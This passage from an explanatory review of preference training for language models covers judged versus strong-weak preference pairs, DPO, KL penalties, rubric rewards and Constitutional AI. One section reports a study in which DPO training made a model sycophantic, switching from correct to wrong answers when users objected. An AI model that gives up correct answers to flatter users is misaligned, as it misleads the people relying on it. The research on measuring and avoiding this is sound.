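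Curci and colleagues then trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same prompts, varying the source of the answers. Judged answers from many models improved all six on average. Answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made half of them worse and left the others either unchanged or well behind their counterparts trained on judged answers. For a seventh model, OLMo 2 1B, the judged data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14. Models trained on data from single pairs became much better at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers but did not improve on the benchmarks, as would be expected if they had learned a stylistic shortcut.

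Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four models tested. Gemma 2 2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but this was well short of the gain from judged data. A varied pool therefore seems to explain only part of the judged data's advantage. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic cues directly, so they haven't shown that the cues caused the poor results.

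These findings conflict with Olmo 3, where strong-weak pairs worked as well as judged ones. Using Qwen3 models can't fully explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues also tested Qwen3 32B against 0.6B. But the studies trained different models on different prompts, and the models Curci and colleagues trained were mostly older. A developer who wants to avoid using a judge should first try strong-weak pairs in a small training run.

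### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

A policy can also learn behaviour that no individual pair displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Every model in the study first answered the same 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The user then replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees.

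Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The rate stayed about the same through the final reinforcement learning. The researchers then repeated the DPO stage on each half of the data separately. Training on strong-weak pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as the full dataset did.

The cause seems to be the difference between the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were the chosen ones, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models and compared each result with:

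ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen model / sycophancy rate of the rejected model)

This ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

Reading the pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversations, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. A language model labelled 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance, so the chosen answers weren't openly more agreeable. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

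The judged pairs may have done better because their answers came from 23 models, rather than because a judge compared them. Blank and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits Curci and colleagues' argument for a varied pool. The results with Tülu 3's data also support it. The judged data slightly lowered the rate of sycophancy, but the rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced the answers, using Qwen3 32B's as the preferred ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones. The models they trained had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they tested only one form of sycophancy, so larger models may behave differently.

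A developer can measure both answer models on a test like this before generating any pairs. If the stronger model is much more sycophantic, choosing another model or a wider pool is safer than filtering the pairs afterwards.

### Pairs from the policy's own answers

On-policy data compare answers that the policy itself has written. If the policy often merges the discount and the tax, a pair that rejects C helps correct a mistake it makes. Rejecting the $88 answer does little for a policy that never writes it. Because one model writes both answers in an on-policy pair, any consistent difference in style between the chosen and rejected answers must come from the judge's preferences, not from differences between two models.

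The main disadvantage of drawing both answers in a pair from one policy is that they are often alike, which leaves only a small difference to learn from. The pairs also go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer has to generate and judge new answers for each round of training.

West-of-N, the method of Pace, Mallinson and colleagues described earlier, widens the gap by drawing 64 answers and pairing the best with the worst. The normal model used earlier for best-of-n shows what this gains. Suppose the judge's score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and the rest of the score comes entirely from length, which is unrelated to quality here. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations:

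| Pair | Better answer chosen | Gap in quality | Gap in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 70% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst of 4 | about 84% | 1.24 | 1.65 |
| Best and worst of 64 | about 99% | 2.81 | 3.75 |

With 64 candidates, nearly every label is correct, even though the judge is mediocre. But the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones even more in length than in quality, so a policy or reward model could still learn mainly to prefer long answers. Checking a sample of labels against people's choices would not reveal this problem. The developer also needs to compare the chosen and rejected answers for length, formatting and tone, and can then limit the differences, as the Olmo 3 team did.

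### Choosing which candidates to label

Finding the best and worst of many candidates normally requires judging them all. Melikidze and colleagues tried to find a useful pair while judging only two. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each write an answer. A small reward model predicts a score for each answer and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The system picks two answers, a judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the verdict before the next batch.

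One of their rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers that could plausibly be furthest apart:

largest plausible gap = (score X + uncertainty X) − (score Y − uncertainty Y)

Suppose the reward model predicts 1.0 for A and −0.3 for D, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 0.3 for C with an uncertainty of 1.0. The predicted gap is widest between A and D, but C might turn out to be very bad. The gap could plausibly be as large as 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 for A over C, compared with 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 for A over D, so the judge compares A with C. A second rule, DRTS, draws random scores from within the reward model's uncertainty range, then pairs a highest-scoring answer with a lowest-scoring one.

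The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from UltraFeedback's prompts. They trained Tülu 3 8B on it with DPO and separately trained a reward model. The gains are in percentage points over the untrained starting model:

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Policy, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of 4 over a random other | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
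| Best over worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Two answers likely to be the best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |

Comparing two answers that are both likely to be excellent is a good way to find the best one, but training on such pairs gave the policy the smallest gain in this table because the answers were too similar, as in Olmo 3. The large lead from pairing the best answer with the worst isn't due only to the pairing rule, because that rule chose from 30 candidates and UltraFeedback's chose from 4.

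Under each of the four best rules, between half and two thirds of the policy's gain came from AlpacaEval 2. Since a language model grades that benchmark, some of the improvement may be in style. On school mathematics, the policy gained 2.2 points under the best-over-worst rule and 3.7 points under UltraFeedback's rule.

The strong-weak pairs gave the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the narrow range of answers that two Qwen models produce. Stylistic cues would also explain it, since learning to tell Qwen3 32B from Qwen3 0.6B does little to help a reward model score answers from other models. Strong-weak pairs also lost much of their advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training methods. A developer who plans to train a reward model therefore has more reason to pay for a judge and a varied pool.

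With DeltaUCB or DRTS, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 pairs from random selection or UltraFeedback's rule. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. For 60,000 prompts, these methods reduce the number of answers the judge reads from 1.8 million to 120,000, but the 30 models still have to write all 1.8 million. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that future work should choose which models to use before any of them writes an answer.

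## Training the model on the preferences

A developer with preference pairs can fit a reward model to them and run reinforcement learning, or train the policy on them directly with DPO. Two other routes don't need stored pairs. They differ in what the judge has to supply and when it runs:

| Route | What the judge supplies | When the judge runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Comparisons | Before training |
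| DPO | Comparisons | Before training |
| Fine-tuning on winners | The best answer to each prompt | Before training |
| Judge as the reward | A score or verdict on every new answer | Throughout training |

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model that the policy also starts from, with one small layer added. That layer turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. For each pair, training scores both answers and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

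loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

P is the probability that A is preferred to C, calculated from their scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If A and C have equal scores, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A scores 1 point higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if C scores 1 point higher, it rises to 1.31.

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels, which keep the judge's probabilities. They describe this as a form of distillation, since a small reward model learns to reproduce the preferences of a large judge.

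Some developers also use the strength of a preference. Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap when it trained Llama 2's reward model. In an example from Lambert's textbook, answers rated 5 and 2 get a margin of 3, so the chosen answer has to score more than 3 points higher for the formula to give it a better than 50% chance of being preferred. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk. Lambert says developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

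More accurate labels seem to lead to a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well the judge's labels agreed with people's, and the one with the more accurate labels had a significantly higher win rate. Two policies are too few to show how much each extra point of agreement raises the win rate.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. PPO, the standard algorithm in early RLHF, trains another network to predict the baseline. Newer algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) sample several answers to each prompt and use their average reward as the baseline.

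The reward also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × ln(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the starting model, so developers call this the KL penalty. β sets its strength. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.9. An answer with a score of 1.5 that has become 1,000 times as likely ends up lower, at 0.8.

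*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the policy initially produces each of the four shirt answers 25% of the time, and the reward model gives them the scores fitted earlier: 0.66 for A, 0.16 for C, −0.10 for B and −0.71 for D.

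| β | A | B | C | D | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 43% | 20% | 26% | 11% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 13% | 22% | 4% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 1.34 |

A strong penalty makes the wrong answer C slightly more common, because its score is above average. If the penalty is weak, the policy produces almost nothing but A. The weak penalty works well here only because A, the top-scoring answer, is correct. If C had the highest score, nearly every answer would be wrong.

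The right value of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. β can also change during training. The method of Umer and colleagues, described earlier, raises it when differences in reward between answers start to come mostly from one aspect of quality.

### Why the reward model goes stale

The reward model usually learns from answers that the starting policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those examples, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". The Pong agents described at the start were an early case, because people had compared only clips from the beginning of training.

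The KL penalty slows this process but doesn't stop it. A more thorough remedy is to pause training, have the judge compare answers from the current policy, and train a new reward model on the results. That takes time, but it is much easier with a model judge than with human labellers, who could take weeks to deliver a new batch.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO removes the reward model by working backwards from the formula for the best policy. If the scores and β determine the new probabilities, the new probabilities also reveal the scores:

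score = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the row for β = 1, A rises from 25% to 43%, a log-ratio of 0.54, while C rises from 25% to 26%, a log-ratio of 0.04. The difference is 0.50, which is exactly the gap between their scores of 0.66 and 0.16. Since the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that gap, the constant cancels out, and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model's scores:

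margin = β × (log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer)

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−margin))]

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about seven times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen answer, and a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

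These log-ratios are sums over all the tokens in an answer, so a small change in each token's probability can produce them. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 2% more likely, the log-ratio is about 2.

In practice, DPO takes three steps:

1. The starting model computes the probability of both answers in every pair. It never changes, so developers can store these numbers and remove the model from memory, which Lambert's textbook says halves peak memory use.
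2. The policy computes its own probabilities for the same answers.
3. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It pushes hardest on pairs that the policy has in the wrong order.

The size of the update is proportional to the probability of the wrong order, computed from the policy's log-ratios. This probability is 0.5 before training, 0.38 in the example, and 0.62 for a pair with the same margin in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

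The method assumes that the starting model could plausibly have written the answers in the dataset. When the pairs come from an unknown or unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and start from that.

DPO is attractive because the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. A developer can test a new set of preference pairs without running a reward model or tuning a reinforcement learning system. But DPO's simple loss has several weaknesses.

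The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also differ by 5, so the loss is again 0.47, even though the policy has become less likely to write either answer. Lambert's textbook says this is common in DPO training. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has judged. In the shirt example, training the model to prefer A to C could make both less likely and the untested $88 answer more likely. Lambert says the practical effect isn't well understood.

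DPO also treats every pair as equally certain. A variant called conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong, which amounts to changing every label from 1 to, say, 0.9. With β at 0.1, the loss is then lowest when the log-ratios differ by about 22, so training no longer pushes the gap wider without limit. A developer with soft labels can use the judge's probability for each pair instead of a fixed share. SimPO, another variant, averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them up, which reduces the influence of length.

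The pairs also stay the same while the policy changes. Online DPO instead samples new answers from the current policy during training and has a judge or reward model label them. This improves the data but removes much of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest route is rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several answers to each prompt:

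loss = −ln(policy's probability of the winning answer)

Training the model on the best answers uses the same software as ordinary fine-tuning. Lambert's textbook lists OpenAI's WebGPT and an early Anthropic assistant among the projects that used this method, often as a baseline for other methods. He notes that there is no standard way to settle details such as which prompts to use.

It can matter a lot whether a developer keeps the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers across the whole dataset. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four answers to each, keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

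When a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the answers, keeping the best answer to each prompt is safer than keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. The model's scores have no fixed zero, so an answer that scores higher than an answer to a different prompt may not be better. Scores from a pointwise judge with a fixed scale are more comparable across prompts, and the developer can use them to drop prompts on which every answer was poor.

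Fine-tuning on the winning answers makes no use of the losing ones. If A wins, the policy learns to write more answers like A, but it gets no training signal that $68 is wrong. The gain is also limited when most of the policy's answers are already good, because the winners then hardly differ from its usual output. This method suits a first experiment, or a developer whose judge can pick a good answer but can't rank the others reliably.

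### The judge as the reward

A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score the policy's new answers during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues call this direct-RLAIF. Their judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, but the reward uses the probabilities of all ten ratings instead of only the most likely one:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 8 and 0.3 to 9, the expected score is 7.9. This score is then rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so 7.9 becomes about 0.53.

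The researchers tested direct-RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS, the weakest of the three judges they had compared. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same judge instead labelled pairs to train a reward model, the figure was 68%. When people compared summaries from the two trained policies, they preferred the direct-RLAIF ones 60% of the time.

Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference: the reward model lost some of the judge's information, and it went stale. The experiment can't separate them. The judge also rated single answers in one case and compared pairs in the other, so it may simply have been better at rating. The 68% shows that a judge that makes many errors can still improve a policy. Errors that follow no pattern tend to cancel out over a large dataset.

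A judge that supplies rewards never trains on the starting policy's answers, so it can't go stale in the same sense. But it slows training, which has to wait for the judge's ratings. With 20,000 prompts and four answers to each, one pass through the data requires 80,000 ratings.

### Generative reward models

A judge used in this way is often called a generative reward model, because it writes its judgment as text instead of producing a number through an added layer. Lambert's textbook says that generative reward models tend to trail ordinary ones on tests of reward models. Results from a strong reasoning judge point the other way. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that they had trained on 6,766 pairs:

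| Test | Small reward model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 44.9% | 78.9% |

In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more appealing style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of the time, also scored below guessing on them, at 46.6%, so the small model's weak result isn't due only to its small dataset.

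The comparison is between a very large model and a small one, so it doesn't show that writing out a judgment is itself better. In the RewardBench 2 results described earlier, a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on average but lost to it on mathematics. These results suggest using a reasoning judge where correctness takes work to check and an ordinary reward model elsewhere.

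The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also about ten times slower. It took 1,113 seconds to evaluate every pair in RewardBench, while the small model took 107 seconds on four GPUs.

### Verdicts within a group of answers

Pairwise verdicts can also serve as rewards, because reinforcement learning needs only to know how an answer compares with the others. In the leave-one-out method that Xu, Lu and colleagues used, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each one's advantage is its average lead over the rest:

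advantage of A = average of (reward A − reward B), (reward A − reward C) and (reward A − reward D)

Each of these differences is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability from a pairwise judge. The next table applies this formula to the earlier shirt verdicts, in which the judge wrongly ranked C second. The last column uses rubric scores, which are explained below.

| Answer | Advantage from pairwise verdicts | Advantage from rubric |
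|---|---|---|
| A | +0.88 | +0.50 |
| B | −0.14 | +0.33 |
| C | +0.21 | −1.00 |
| D | −0.95 | +0.17 |

With the pairwise verdicts, training makes the wrong answer more likely and two correct ones less likely.

Instead of comparing every pair of answers, a judge can compare each answer with one reference answer, which takes fewer comparisons. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If all the answers in a group win or all lose, their advantages are all 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so the reference has to be about as good as the policy's own answers. The advantages are also all 0 when a judge scores the answers directly and gives every one the same score, such as 8.

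### Rubric scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the model's output, as with the answer to a sum or code that has tests. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend this to tasks with no single right answer, using the judge's marks as the reward. He traces the approach to late 2024 and 2025 and cites *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues (2025) among the works that reported gains.

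One simple formula for the reward is:

reward = sum of the weights of the items that apply / sum of the positive weights

A rubric for the shirt question could give 5 points for the amount $66, 2 for showing the discount and the tax as separate steps, and 1 for taking three sentences or fewer. Merging the two percentages could subtract 2 points. A then gets 8 out of 8, or 1.00. B loses the point for length and gets 0.88, and D shows no steps and gets 0.75. C gets the point for length but merges the percentages, so its reward is −0.13. The table above shows the resulting advantages, which now make only the wrong answer less likely.

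The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, which takes fewer calls but doesn't show how much each item counted. Huang, Cheng and colleagues used this version when they compared three kinds of judge reward on Llama 3.1 8B. As reported earlier, rubrics did far better than plain ratings and about as well as comparisons against a reference answer. The pattern was the same for Qwen3 8B, whose average score rose from 54.0 before training to 63.0 with plain ratings, 67.0 with comparisons and 67.1 with rubrics.

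For general chat, writing a rubric for every prompt may not be worth the extra work if good reference answers are available. In this experiment, GPT-4o both wrote the references and graded the benchmarks, which may have helped the comparison method.

### Using the judge's reasons

All these rewards reduce the judge's verdict to a number, although a reasoning judge also explains what was wrong with an answer. Huang, Cheng and colleagues tried to use these explanations too, in a method called GOLF. It collects the failed answers to a prompt with the judge's criticism of each, and asks the policy to write better ones. If the original group of answers did poorly, one successful rewrite replaces a failed answer before the policy trains. The policy can then still learn from prompts on which every original answer failed.

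GOLF raised Llama 3.1 8B's average to 50.2, compared with 40.9 for the best alternative, which used the judge's criticism of one answer at a time. Nearly half of the 9.3-point lead came from one measure, the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval. On Qwen3 8B, GOLF led the best alternative by only 2.2 points, so its lead may be smaller on stronger models.

### Calling the judge only when the reward model is unsure

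In October 2025, Xu, Lu and colleagues developed a compromise in which a fast reward model compares most pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 compares only the pairs the reward model is uncertain about.

The method needs to distinguish uncertainty caused by disagreement among people from uncertainty caused by gaps in the reward model's training. A reward model may give A and B nearly equal chances of being preferred because people disagree about how long an answer should be, and a stronger judge won't settle that disagreement. But if the pair is about contract law and the reward model was trained mostly on casual chat, its prediction may be wrong even when it gives one answer a high probability, and a stronger judge could help.

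To find pairs of the second kind, the researchers measured how far each pair's internal representation lay from those in the training data:

uncertainty = √(1 + constant × variance)

The reward model takes both answers as input and predicts the gap between their scores. The variance of the predicted gap is close to 0 for familiar pairs and grows with distance from them. Uncertainty about separate scores is harder to interpret, because two reward models can give different scores to every answer to a prompt and still produce the same gaps.

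During training, the system handles each pair in three steps:

1. The reward model predicts the gap in both orders and averages the results.
2. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system uses that gap.
3. If it is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and names a winner or a tie. A win counts as a large gap and a tie as no gap.

The threshold determines how many pairs go to the judge. The next table compares this routing with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random. The times are for the uncertainty method.

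| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy | Accuracy, random routing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | – | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | – | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | – | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
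| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | – | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, the judge provided most of its benefit with fewer than half of the calls. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly understates the time that routing by uncertainty takes. Routing by uncertainty still did better than random routing in about the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541.

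The trained policies differed much less. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts with four answers to each. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, the win rate was 24.5% before training, 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs went to the judge. Sending a similar share of pairs, chosen at random, gave 28.5%. The researchers didn't report results for a policy trained only on the judge's verdicts, so it isn't clear how much improvement was possible. Routing can't correct a reward model that is wrong about familiar pairs, for example because its training labels favoured long answers.

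### The policy as its own judge

The judge can be the same size as the policy, or even the same model. Lee and colleagues used the same PaLM 2 XS checkpoint as the judge and as the starting policy in a test on helpful dialogue. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University applied this idea in repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and trained with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The improved model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round. The researchers reported that its judging improved along with its answers. A follow-up that year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, also had the model judge its own judgments and trained it on the results.

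The loop helps little when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one, as it was for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. A policy that makes the mistake in answer C will choose C when it judges its own answers, and training on that choice then makes the mistake more likely.

Later methods therefore give the model some outside information when it judges. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) compared its own answers using rubrics, and its developers kept training its judgment on tasks with checkable results. In another approach, which Lambert calls on-policy self-distillation, developers give the model a hint that it won't have when people use it, such as a note about a mistake it has just made. The model continues its answer with the hint, then learns to write the same continuation without it. This provides a training signal for each token instead of one score per answer.

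### What developers use

Published comparisons show no clear winner between DPO and reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes in a textbook, based on several reports, that reinforcement learning is slightly better, probably because the policy learns from its own current answers. In tests by Umer and colleagues that started from Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3% with DPO, 41.9% with GRPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model, and 44.7% with SimPO. The reward model, the data and the details of the loss can evidently matter as much as the choice between reinforcement learning and direct methods such as DPO and SimPO.

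Lambert advises most developers to start with DPO on model-labelled pairs. The team behind SmolLM 3, another open model from 2025, independently chose the same strong-weak pairs for DPO as the Olmo 3 team. Lambert expects more preference training to move back to reinforcement learning, because developers of reasoning models already have the systems for it.

Lambert describes parts of the training recipes for two of the 2026 models, both of which add distillation to reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separate expert models served as teachers for one final model, which wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teachers gave each token. For Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, a judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs. When the judge found a bug, it inserted a hint, and the model trained by self-distillation on its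 own corrected continuation.

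## When to use human labels, model labels or both

All of these training methods can use comparisons made by people, a model or both. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, was an early example of using both, with people judging helpfulness and a model judging harmlessness.

### Constitutional AI

Before using a model as the judge, Bai and colleagues wrote 217 difficult comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to add to 221 older ones. On the combined set, large models that reasoned before choosing were almost as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

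The researchers started with a model trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. It answered 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. The model then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time following a written principle. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

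The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge compared them using one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two answers became a soft label. The researchers trained one reward model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 in which people had picked the more helpful answer.

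Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.40 and 0.60, which changed 0.99 to 0.60, for example.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which had been common in Anthropic's earlier model.

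The test didn't compare human and model labels fairly, though, because it judged the older policy by a different standard from the one it had learned. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless answer, and few answers are more harmless than a flat refusal. Bai and colleagues themselves think these labels rewarded evasiveness. In the new test, workers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasive one.

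The experiment does show that a developer can easily change the standard when a model does the labelling. When the policy's answers seemed too accusatory, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions and pay for new comparisons.

People still decided what counted as harm, but through 16 principles instead of tens of thousands of labels. That makes the standard easier to read and dispute, but it also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the principles. The researchers admitted that they had chosen theirs ad hoc and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

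### Training the same policy on each kind of label

Lee and colleagues compared human and model labels directly in 2023. For summaries, they took OpenAI's dataset of 92,000 human comparisons and had PaLM 2 Large label the pairs again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small model, which had no previous preference training. People then ranked the resulting summaries, with no ties allowed.

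| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In the uncorrected figures, no difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries than the starting model, averaging 164 and 161 characters compared with its 132, and the extra length explains much of their lead over it.

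For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF policy's and 64% of the starting model's. The RLAIF policy's lead was significant, but the human training labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who may have judged harmlessness differently from the people who rated the answers for this study.

The policies trained with human labels and with model labels did equally well on summaries and helpfulness, although their reward models differed in accuracy. On human comparisons held back from training, the reward model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time for summaries and 76.0% for helpfulness, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for the one trained on model labels. This test favours human labels because the held-back comparisons came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward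 model can score higher by learning those annotators' habits, even if other people don't share them.

The researchers noticed that summaries from the RLHF policy sometimes included invented details, such as the writer's age, and that summaries from the RLAIF policy sometimes contained run-on sentences. In a blind ranking of 70 examples, there was no significant difference between the two policies in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

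Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on both sets of labels. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone in the same test, again not a significant difference. However, the model had labelled the same pairs as the people, so the mixture contained no new prompts or answers. They suggest two alternatives they didn't try. One is to train on model labels first and then have people compare the improved policy's answers. The other is to collect far more model labels than human ones.

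Mixing did help with the UltraFeedback data described earlier, where adding human comparisons made the reward model more accurate.

These results are old and cover only short summaries and chat, and current models are much better than the judge used. But the benchmark results described earlier suggest that judges have improved mainly at assessing answers to questions with a right answer, not at predicting people's preferences. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that later studies with broader tests, including reasoning, support having a model label most pairs and people label the hard ones. He adds that no study has found the best balance across all domains.

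### The objection about stronger judges

In a common recipe, a small model learns first from answers that a teacher model wrote, and then from a judge's preferences between answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent gain from the second step came from using a judge stronger than the teacher, so the improvement may have little to do with comparing answers.

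Suppose the teacher merges the discount and the tax, as in answer C, and the policy copies the mistake. A stronger judge model then labels $66 as better than $68, and the policy improves. The developer might have got the same improvement by having the judge model write the example answers instead of the teacher. To find out, the developer can fine-tune a second copy of the policy on the judge model's answers and compare the two policies.

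The objection is weaker against Lee and colleagues. Their policies also improved when the judge was the same size as the policy or even the same checkpoint, and a stronger judge can't explain those gains. On summaries, the results with the small and large judges weren't significantly different.

The control is still worth running, because fine-tuning is simpler than preference training and may turn out to be enough.

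### Noise and bias

Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about RLAIF that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer an answer and the probability that the model prefers it. Noise is random variation in individual labels.

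Take a pair in which 80% of people would prefer A to C. If annotators click the wrong button 20% of the time, A's share of the labels falls to:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

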